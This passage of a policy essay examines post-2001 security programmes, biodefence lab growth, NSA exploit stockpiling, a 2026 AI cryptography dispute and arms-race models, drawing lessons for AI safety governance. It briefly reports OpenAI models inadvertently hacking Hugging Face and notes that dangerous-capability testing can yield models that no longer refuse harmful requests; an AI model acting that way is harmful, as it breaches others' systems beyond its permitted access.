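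The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent two years examining the centres and published its findings in October 2012. Its staff reviewed more than 600 unclassified reports from a period of about a year and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. Homeland Security replied that the investigation was out of date, inaccurate and too focused on the reports, and that it ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. It is reasonable to object to judging the centres by their reports, but the department's reply implies that their main benefit may not have been catching terrorists.

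The TSA called its behaviour-detection programme Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques, or SPOT. Officers watched each passenger in the queue for less than 30 seconds and gave points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers who scored above one threshold got a search and a conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. If their score rose above a second threshold, the officers called the police. By 2012 about 3,000 officers were doing this at 176 airports. Annual spending grew from $21 million in 2007 to about $200 million from 2010 onward.

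The TSA had tried SPOT at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004, but only to see whether airports could run it. *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked for evidence that it worked. Meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies showed that people judging deception from behaviour are right about 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. At 49 airports over two years, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and about 8,700 of those to the police, who arrested 365. The recorded grounds for arrest were false documents, immigration status, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other".

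In 2011, a government-commissioned study found that SPOT was better than random selection at finding "high-risk" passengers, such as people with false documents. But officers did not always select the comparison group at random. At one airport they called out a number that came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. At others, managers excluded types of passenger they thought it unreasonable to search. The officers also knew which passengers belonged to which group. GAO concluded that the study could not show whether SPOT was effective. By then the programme had cost about $900 million.

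### Accurate detectors and rare plotters

Even a far better detector would have struggled, because terrorists are so rare. Suppose that 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are plotting attacks, and that a system classifies both plotters and innocent people correctly 99 percent of the time. It flags 2,970 of the plotters. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 299,997,000 innocent people, or 2,999,970. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is therefore:

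2,970 ÷ (2,970 + 2,999,970) ≈ 0.001

Only about one in a thousand of the people the system flags is a plotter. The system misses only 30 plotters, but the police would have to investigate 3 million people to find the rest. In 2009, more than 100 agents from the FBI's Denver office alone investigated one suspect, Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway.

A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by the share of plotters the system flags divided by the share of innocent people it flags. For the imaginary system, that is 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99, which raises the odds from about 1 to 100,000 to about 1 to 1,000. If SPOT officers were right 54 percent of the time with liars and honest people alike, each flag they raised would multiply the odds by 0.54 ÷ 0.46, or about 1.2.

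Screening in stages can help. A second, independent test of the same accuracy would leave about 30,000 innocent people and 2,940 plotters flagged, so 9 percent of the flags would be right. A third would raise that to about 91 percent. These figures assume that the tests make independent errors, but if one system flags an innocent person for frequent calls to Somalia, the next will probably do so for the same reason.

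Starting with a smaller group helps more. If investigators have already identified 1,000 people with some tie to known terrorists, and 10 of them are plotters, the same detector correctly flags about 10 people and wrongly flags about 10, so about half of its flags are right.

This arithmetic is a strong objection to Total Information Awareness and SPOT, which looked for suspects among people in general, and a weaker one to the telephone programme, in which every search began with a suspicious number. The problem with the telephone programme was that the FBI usually had the same information already.

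### Why weak tools lasted

An official who closes a security programme risks being blamed if an attack follows, while one who keeps a useless programme is rarely held responsible. Officials also risked little by adding a name to the no-fly list, but could expect public anger if they left out the wrong one. On 25 December 2009, a passenger who was not on the list tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, although his father had warned American officials about him. After weeks of criticism, the government lowered the standard for putting people on the list. By early 2012 the list had about 21,000 names, roughly twice as many as a year before.

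Blame avoidance may also have kept the telephone programme running. Benton Institute's *Obama Administration Considered Ending NSA Phone Records Program In '09* (2014) describes dissent inside the NSA, led by a senior official who argued that the programme exceeded the agency's foreign mandate and would do little to stop plots. The Obama administration considered ending the collection but decided not to. According to Associated Press' *AP Exclusive*, the proposal to end it later went to Congress and failed again. Fear of blame would explain both decisions, but so would a sincere belief that the records might one day be useful.

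Employees also have reasons to warn politicians about the next attack. When the White House proposed in its 2018 budget to abolish the jobs of the TSA's behaviour detection officers, their union, AFGE, pointed to attacks at airports in Brussels, Paris and Istanbul. Those attacks were evidence that airports faced a threat, but they were not evidence that watching for nervous passengers would stop it.

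Secrecy protected weak programmes by hiding their poor results from people who might have acted on them. Dilanian (2015) reported in *AP* that the NSA had considered abandoning the telephone programme in the months before Snowden's leak, because some officials thought its costs outweighed its meagre benefits. After the leak, the agency's leaders defended it strongly in public without mentioning these doubts. The surveillance court had heard only from the government's lawyers, and no judge wrote an opinion explaining why the programme was legal until August 2013, seven years after the court first approved it.

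Secrecy also makes it easy to claim credit. Officials often cited the subway plot as a success for the telephone programme, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012) reported that Homeland Security credited the fusion centres with helping to uncover it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the NSA intercepted emails asking for advice on mixing explosives on 6 and 7 September 2009, while it was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The FBI traced the emails to Zazi in Colorado and followed him to New York. After an associate told him about the investigation, Zazi gave up the plan and flew home. The telephone records supplied a previously unknown number for one accomplice, whom the FBI already knew about.

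Secrecy at the TSA hampered even the official reviewers. Homeland Security asked 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals to assess the method of the 2011 study, but the TSA did not show them the individual signs that SPOT officers looked for, the data or the full results. The TSA had a reason to keep the signs from the public, since a terrorist who knew them could try to hide them, but showing them to reviewers with security clearances would not have added much risk. The TSA later gave GAO 178 sources to support a shorter list of signs. GAO judged in *Aviation Security* (2017) that 175 of the sources contained no valid evidence for those signs. Most were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites.

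A tool that fails at its original purpose can also stay in use because people find another use for it. This is one form of function creep, the use of a tool or power for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Staff at one fusion centre wrote a report on a Muslim community group's reading list. Others wrote about Americans who spoke at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting. SPOT, which the TSA had designed to find terrorists, led to arrests over drugs, warrants and immigration. GAO cited a 2008 warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, that catching drug smugglers and people with outstanding warrants doesn't show that a method can catch terrorists.

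The term "function creep" assumes that officials sincerely intended the original purpose. Senate findings quoted in emptywheel's *The Senate Report on Fusion Center Fails to Ask or Answer* (2012) raise some doubt about this. Riegle, a former Homeland Security official who had promoted the centres, told investigators that access to local information was "a selling point to the Feds" and not really a principal reason for federal support. If local agencies wanted the centres anyway, the threat of terrorism may have served mainly to get federal money. That would fit the rival explanation, in which interests come first and threat language follows.

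Function creep isn't inevitable, though. The oversight board warned that a database of the whole nation's calls created a risk of it, but found no evidence that NSA officials were using the records to harass or intimidate anyone. The agency did break the court's rules repeatedly, mostly by accident, and the board blamed the programme's complexity and vast scale.

### Deterrence and targeted surveillance

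Defenders of these programmes point out that counting plots misses deterrence. If SPOT persuaded a terrorist not to try an airport, there would be no arrest to count. Attacks on American aviation are also so rare that comparing airports with and without SPOT would not show whether it worked. The TSA had the same difficulty with its armed air marshals, who cost about $800 million a year. GAO found in 2017 that the agency had no data on how effective either programme was.

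Deterrence is a fair argument for visible officers, and perhaps for air marshals, because travellers know that one may be on board. The telephone programme was secret until 2013, so it couldn't deter people who didn't know about it. Two of the oversight board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed the majority's call to end the programme, and Brand argued that its value might become clear only when another large plot was under way. That is a reason to keep the database only if the records would help in such an emergency, and they had not helped to stop an attack in any of the four urgent cases on the government's list.

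Section 702 provides the strongest evidence that surveillance can work. It lets the government collect the content of emails, calls and other messages when it reasonably believes the target is a foreigner outside the United States. Of the 54 successes on the government's list, 42 involved this programme and not the telephone records. In a second report in July 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board judged the programme valuable and effective. In about 30 of the cases the Board reviewed, Section 702 had given investigators their first lead to unknown terrorists or plots.

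The same board, with access to the same agencies, reached opposite verdicts on the two programmes within six months, so its criticism of the telephone programme is hard to dismiss as hostility to surveillance. Base rates partly explain the difference. Analysts using Section 702 choose particular foreign targets, so they start with a group in which terrorists are less rare. They can also read the messages, and an email about explosives is more informative than the fact that two people spoke.

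A valuable tool can still be used for other purposes. Section 702 surveillance also collects Americans' communications with foreign targets. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI had searched this data for information about people arrested during protests and donors to a congressional campaign.

### What ended the programmes

Three of the four programmes ended. Congress stopped Total Information Awareness first, in September 2003, after months of press coverage and bipartisan objections. In the Congressional Record's *Joint Explanatory Statement* (2003), negotiators from both houses agreed to eliminate its funding and told the Pentagon to close the office that ran it immediately. The office was easy to close because it ran research projects, and no police force or agency yet depended on a finished system.

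Congress removed the public programme and its budget line, but the government remained interested in the method, and part of the technology survived. The negotiators let four projects continue, which dealt with disease outbreaks, wargaming and the automatic processing of foreign languages. *Congress Kills TIA Program* (Mark, 2003) noted that the negotiators also left intelligence agencies free to use tools from the programme for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that two of the programme's central projects had moved to a research unit at the NSA under new code names.

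Bulk telephone collection lasted 14 years and ended only after a leak, a critical official review and a federal appeals court ruling in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorise it. The law was also about to expire, so the power would have ended even if Congress had done nothing. The NSA stopped the collection on 29 November 2015, two weeks after gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in Paris, so a fading threat doesn't explain the decision very well. The NSA suspended the replacement scheme in early 2019 after technical faults gave it records it had no right to receive. The legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

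SPOT continued for years after GAO questioned its scientific basis in 2010. In 2013, GAO recommended limiting its funding until the TSA had proof that it worked, but Homeland Security refused. In a law passed in March 2015, Congress withheld $25 million from the TSA's headquarters until the agency reported on its evidence. According to GAO, the TSA closed the separate programme in fiscal year 2017 and moved about 2,660 officers and $196 million to ordinary passenger screening. Closure was probably easier because most of the officers kept a job and the agency kept the money.

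Fusion centres are the exception. Dansky (2012) reported that the full Senate committee on homeland security rejected its subcommittee's findings within days and praised the centres for a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". States and cities own the centres, so Congress had no single office to close. Almost every senator also had a centre in their home state, and the police there liked it. The network later grew to about 80 centres.

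These endings contradict the strong form of Leicht's prediction that securitisation is irreversible. The two programmes that ended after years of operation had each been reviewed by outsiders with access to the agency's own data, and Congress then had a practical way to act on the review, through an expiry date or control of the budget. Good evidence alone was not enough to close a programme, as the fusion centres showed. Total Information Awareness ended without a measured failure because its critics challenged it before it had users.

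### What carries over to AI

Any system that searches millions of AI users' conversations for a few dangerous ones faces the same base-rate problem as the search for rare plotters. The imbalance of blame also applies, because if an AI testing body closes a cyber programme and a serious attack follows, its director will have to explain the closure, whatever the programme had achieved. A body that keeps its test results secret may also claim successes that outsiders can't check. Expiry dates and reviewers with access to classified results would help with AI programmes for the same reasons they helped with the telephone records.

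Safeguards against AI misuse should be easier to measure than airport security, because the TSA could not bring real terrorists into an airport and count how many its officers caught. An evaluator can give a model the same dangerous task a thousand times, with and without a safeguard, and count the failures before a disaster happens.

The base-rate problem also changes when the danger comes from the model itself. A plotter is one person among millions, while every copy of a model has the same weights, so a fault in one copy is probably present in all of them. Testers look for the rare situations that trigger the fault, and once they find one, they can reproduce it.

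The US centre is also smaller, with a budget of $10 million a year, about a twentieth of what the TSA was spending on SPOT. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily, whereas the NSA could compel telephone companies to hand over their records. So far the centre has no large workforce to protect and no network of local users like the one that saved the fusion centres. If it gains these, closing it or changing its work will become harder.

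Counterterrorism offers little guidance on alignment because it had no comparable branch of research for surveillance to displace. The nearest parallel is the end of SPOT, the TSA's behaviour detection programme. When it ended, the TSA used its officers and money to handle growing numbers of passengers at checkpoints, so the programme had been taking staff from work the agency needed done.

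## When defence creates new dangers: pathogens and software flaws

Defence against germs and computer break-ins risks causing an attack, because the defenders have to handle the weapon. A researcher who tests an anthrax vaccine needs live anthrax. An agency that wants to know how an enemy could enter its networks has to look for the flaws, and sometimes has to write a program that exploits them. The surveillance programmes that followed the 2001 attacks wasted money and intruded on privacy, but they could hardly cause an attack themselves.

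Every laboratory that stores a pathogen is another place it can escape from, and everyone with access could make a mistake or steal a sample. A defensive programme can therefore lower the danger from foreign enemies while raising the danger from accidents and insiders. Whether the country ends up safer depends on which effect is larger.

### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had spent about $50 million on biodefence in fiscal year 2001. Within three years it was spending more than $1.5 billion a year.

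Much of the work needed high-containment laboratories, which have sealed rooms and filtered air. According to GAO, 415 laboratories at the second-highest safety level were registered to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins in 2004, and 1,495 were registered in 2010. GAO also found that no federal agency was responsible for deciding how many the country needed. A commission created by Congress reported that nearly 15,000 people had permission to handle these materials by 2008. No comparable figure exists for 2001, because laboratories did not have to register everything they held until Congress changed the law in 2002.

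The FBI eventually concluded that the anthrax letters had come from inside the biodefence programme. It named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, who had spent years working on anthrax vaccines. Investigators suggested that Ivins feared for the future of the vaccine work and wanted to revive interest in it. He died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

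For the genetic part of its case, the FBI compared the spores in the letters with more than 1,000 laboratory samples of the same strain, and the matches led to a flask that Ivins kept. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found this evidence consistent with the FBI's account but weaker than the FBI had claimed. The same genetic variants might have arisen separately in another culture, and the science alone could not settle where the spores came from. The committee did not review the FBI's other evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, and took no position on his guilt.

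These doubts matter less for the argument about defence than for Ivins's reputation, because a laboratory was the likely source even if the FBI had the wrong man. The committee agreed that the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which only about twenty laboratories, most of them American, were known to hold in its deadly form. But the letters came before the great expansion, so they show that a defensive programme can supply an attacker, not whether the later growth made another attack more likely.

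Accidents after 2001 are better evidence on that point. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the laboratory, and the university failed to report it as the law required. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax. In 2015 the Army discovered that staff at one of its sites in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, believing they had killed it. Samples had reached nearly 200 laboratories. Lapses have been frequent, but they have done little harm so far. None of these accidents killed anyone, and anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person.

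### How the risk grows with the number of sites

Suppose that each site has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious leak in any year, and that a leak at one site makes a leak at another no more or less likely. A single site then gets through the year safely with a probability of 0.999, and *n* sites all do so with a probability of 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one leak is:

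P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Sites | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 200 | 18% | 86% |

The 0.1 percent is invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for real laboratories. But the calculation shows how much safer each site must become to offset growth in the number of sites. With 200 sites, each would need a yearly risk of 0.01 percent, a tenth of the original, to bring the total back to 2 percent. New laboratories may manage this if they have better equipment, but they may also hire less experienced people.

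Real sites also share suppliers and procedures, so a single mistake can cause many leaks. The Army's faulty method of killing anthrax, for example, put live samples in nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade. If leaks cluster in this way, the chance of at least one in a given year is lower than the formula suggests, but a year with any leaks will have more of them on average.

Defenders of the spending can point out that it paid for anthrax treatments, emergency planning in states and hospitals, and enough smallpox vaccine for every American. It also supported a safer smallpox vaccine for people with weak immune systems, which doctors used in 2022 against an outbreak of mpox, a related disease. These gains could well outweigh the added risk of a leak.

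Smallpox also shows that a country can spend heavily on defence without increasing the number of sites that hold the pathogen. Under an international agreement, only two laboratories may keep the live virus, one in Atlanta and one in Russia. Manufacturers make the vaccine from a different, much milder virus, so the United States could build its stockpile without giving the smallpox virus to anyone else. Two sites are much easier to guard than 1,495, though the limit is not perfect. In 2014, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

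Unlike airport screening, biodefence also had a neighbouring field of research that security money might have displaced. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter to the director of the NIH. They had counted grants before and after 2001 and found that grants to study likely bioweapons had increased about fifteenfold, while those for other disease-causing microbes had fallen by 27 percent. NIH leaders replied that Congress had added the biodefence money because of the attacks and would not otherwise have given it to microbiology. Both sides may be right, because researchers tend to apply for the grants that exist, so even new money could draw them away from other diseases. Alignment research could lose people to security work in the same way, even if its budget were not cut.

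### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA protects American government systems and breaks into foreign ones. These jobs conflict whenever the agency finds a flaw in software that both Americans and foreigners use. If it tells the manufacturer, the flaw gets fixed for everyone, including the agency's targets. If it keeps quiet, it can go on spying, but everyone else stays exposed to anyone who finds or steals the same flaw.

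EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years and had gathered extraordinary intelligence with it. In 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue a month later.

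In May, attackers whom the American and British governments later identified as North Korean used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment. WannaCry reached about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue, along with other tools, in NotPetya. They aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion.

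An earlier warning from the NSA would have given WannaCry's victims years instead of weeks to install the repair, although the agency's defenders rightly note that it was available two months before the attack and the victims had not installed it. Such tools can also get out in ways other than theft. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of some NSA tools since 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. The group may have copied them after seeing the NSA use them in an attack.

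The government decides which flaws to disclose through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. It works roughly as follows:

1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies with an interest, and each has five working days to say whether it wants the flaw disclosed or kept.
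3. If they disagree, a board with members from about ten departments and agencies discusses the case and, if necessary, votes. The board weighs how widely people use the product, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and how useful it is for spying.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally informs the manufacturer within seven working days. If it chooses secrecy, it looks at the case again every year.

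Some flaws never enter the process, for example when an agency learns of them under a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but not how long it had used them first. The stockpile may be smaller than people assume. At a hacker conference in 2016, most of the audience guessed that it held hundreds of flaws, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016). Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who had studied the process, put the number in the dozens. But the number of flaws is a poor measure of danger, since EternalBlue, a single tool, targeted Windows, which ran on most of the world's office computers.

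Much of the disagreement over stockpiling is about how often someone else finds the same flaw. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research organisation, studied about 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7 percent of such a stock each year. At that rate, if an agency keeps a flaw for five years, there is about a 25 percent chance that someone else will find it. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws in browsers and phones the same year and put the annual rate at 15 percent or more. At 15 percent, the chance over five years is about 56 percent.

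Both estimates date from when people did most of the searching. If several companies and countries now have AI models that can search the same software, rediscovery should be faster, which weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret. In *After the Flood*, Michael Daniel (2026) argues that the large number of flaws found by AI requires changes to the government's process, which he oversaw in the Obama White House and publicly defended at the time.

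### Testing AI for dangerous abilities

An evaluator testing whether an AI model could help a criminal has to try to get that help from it. If the attempt is half-hearted, the evaluator may declare a dangerous model safe, because a model that fails a casual test may succeed with better instructions or extra tools. A good test can therefore leave behind a record of what the model did, tools that helped it, and sometimes a version of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests. All of this needs guarding, and each company, institute or contractor that holds a copy adds a site to the sum above.

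The comparison between software flaws and pathogens has limits. A thief can copy a file without removing it, which makes leaks harder to detect, but a software flaw becomes mostly harmless once people have repaired it. An AI model can also do damage without being stolen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner.

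The US government has set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. Collecting flaws in one place revives the NSA's old conflict, since an agency could use a list of unrepaired flaws to break into systems as easily as to fix them. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the official promises were overblown but expected the clearinghouse to help organisations decide what to repair first.

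### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, became the hardest test of these arrangements. The first public signs came in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new weaknesses that the company's Mythos model had helped to find in two algorithms. These weaknesses did not put any working system at risk.

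Private conversations with the government were more alarming. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the US centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

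On 2 December the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The offices did not name the affected algorithms. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

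Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They planned to move their own systems to the newer algorithms by mid-2027, several years early. They did not mention a pause, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

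That view came from Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Goldwasser accepts that researchers should be careful about how and when they disclose a weakness, so that defenders have time to respond, but not that they should slow the research itself. People trust an algorithm because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so they have less reason to trust it if the experts stop trying. No one can assume, either, that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

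The NSA appears to want more than careful disclosure. In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, two anonymous sources said all three companies had paused their research at the agency's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei was less sure that all three had complied. The same sources said the NSA was also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first. It was unclear whether these would become formal requirements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

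A pause in the research helps if China would have to steal the knowledge, because there would be less to steal, but it mostly delays defenders if Chinese researchers can find it themselves. One of the Reuters sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Two American companies also found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which supports Goldwasser's position, although neither has said whether they found the same ones.

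However, the case for secrecy is stronger here than it was with EternalBlue. Microsoft could fix Windows in one release, but a cryptographic algorithm has to be replaced separately in banking systems, browsers, phones and government systems, so a published method for breaking it would stay dangerous for years. This is a good reason to withhold the method, but a weaker reason to withhold the names of the vulnerable algorithms, because organisations need them to decide what to replace first.

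A right to see findings first would also give them to the NSA, the country's main codebreaking agency. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. The agency's history supports both trust and suspicion. In the 1970s it helped strengthen a civilian encryption standard against a form of attack that outsiders did not yet know about. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that it had planted a weakness in another standard, which NIST then withdrew.

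In this case the NSA behaved more like a defender. According to VandeHei, it issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected, and it made its own spying harder by urging everyone to adopt stronger algorithms. Soghoian, a critic of the agency, calls the NSA the most useful source of technical information in the affair, ahead of NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards.

The episode only partly fits the argument about capability buildup. Officials feared a foreign adversary and responded by asking companies to stop developing a dangerous ability, which is the opposite of a race. But the restraint applied to the companies, and no one outside the government knows whether the NSA paused its own codebreaking research. Under the proposed rules, the agency would also learn of new weaknesses before almost anyone else.

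## Naming a rival: arms races and lowered safety standards

The NSA worried that China might steal the results of cryptography research, so it asked American companies to stop that research. Elsewhere in AI policy, fear of China has usually led officials to conclude that American companies should go faster. If two countries are racing, the other can catch up during every month that one spends on safety tests. But a government that prepares for a race may start one by persuading its rival to prepare too.

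### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive steps make the other less secure, so both arm. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) contrasted it with ordinary life, where putting bars on your windows alarms only burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and stop German trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon against them. Jervis thought they were right about the German fleet but often overlooked the threat their own ships posed to Germany.

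Officials find it hard to see themselves as a threat. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that any nation claiming the new NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet complaint about NATO was evidence of Soviet aggression.

In a 1976 book, Jervis gave two opposite accounts of how such mistakes lead to war. In the spiral model, a government makes threats to improve its rival's behaviour, but the rival gets frightened and arms, and the first government concludes that it should have threatened harder. The usual example is the naval race before 1914. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions for the same purpose, but the rival takes them for weakness and demands more. The usual example is the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler.

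Which model is right depends mainly on what the rival wants. According to *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, while conciliation is safer against a country that only wants to keep what it has. The handout adds that concessions are riskier when they increase the other side's power to take more, as selling advanced computer chips to a rival might.

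A rival's intentions are difficult or even impossible to know, as Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024) points out. Knowing about the security dilemma doesn't protect a government from misjudging them. According to Jervis, British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War. In a passage quoted in Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, Jervis advises people debating policy to ask what behaviour by the adversary would count as evidence against their own view.

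### A race that neither side wants

A simple game shows how much depends on belief. Two countries each choose between restraint and racing, and the numbers are the value of each outcome to one of them:

| | The other shows restraint | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | 4 | 0 |
| **Racing** | 3 | 2 |

Jervis used the same order of preferences, which comes from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters eat best if everyone helps to trap the stag, but a hunter who stays at his post while another runs after a rabbit goes hungry. Two countries with these preferences both like mutual restraint best, so neither gains by starting an arms race with a partner it trusts.

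Let *p* be the probability, in one country's estimate, that the other will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice if:

4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3

A country that puts the probability that the other will hold back at 0.8 expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. If its officials start describing the other country as an enemy bent on victory, and the estimate falls to 0.5, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so it races. If both countries change their estimates this way, both race, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had held back. Each will also see the other racing and conclude that its suspicion was right.

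Threat framing can start the race without changing that estimate. Suppose officials persuade themselves that falling behind would be a national catastrophe, so that the 0 in the table becomes −4. Restraint now requires *p* to be above 6/7, or about 0.86, so a country that still puts *p* at 0.8 will race. When American officials debated the hydrogen bomb, supporters of a crash programme thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, while opponents thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead.

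Officials may also leave the best outcome out of their comparison. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared the results if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did. Jervis noted that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

Some economists think the AI race is instead a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In the table, this would happen if racing alone were worth 5. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under that definition, a country that pauses alone always loses, and both countries reduce alignment to the bare minimum. But the definition that produces this result gives no weight to a disaster that would harm both countries. Whether the AI race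 is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much a winner would gain and how dangerous the race is, and nobody has measured either.

### Enmity and safety in *Racing to the Precipice*

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety the competitors in such a race would give up. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

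A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, that neither knows anyone's capability, and that both have chosen the same safety level *s*. Each then wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, it gains something and loses something:

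1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
2. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/2.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

*se*/μ = 1/2, so *s* = μ/(2*e*)

If this comes to 1 or more, both teams choose total safety. With μ set at 1, an enmity (*e*) of 0.5 gives a safety level of 1 and no risk of disaster. The risk rises to one in three at an enmity of 0.75 and one in two at an enmity of 1, though the technology and the teams' abilities stay the same. Threat framing enters the model here, because describing a rival's success as a catastrophe raises *e*.

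Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. With μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and, surprisingly, so does knowing how far ahead the leader is. If everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team, so it will overtake unless losing is at least as good. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its safety level no higher than Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level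 is 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. A government that names a rival usually sends its spies to measure the rival's progress, and in this model, discovering that the rival is close behind makes the race more dangerous.

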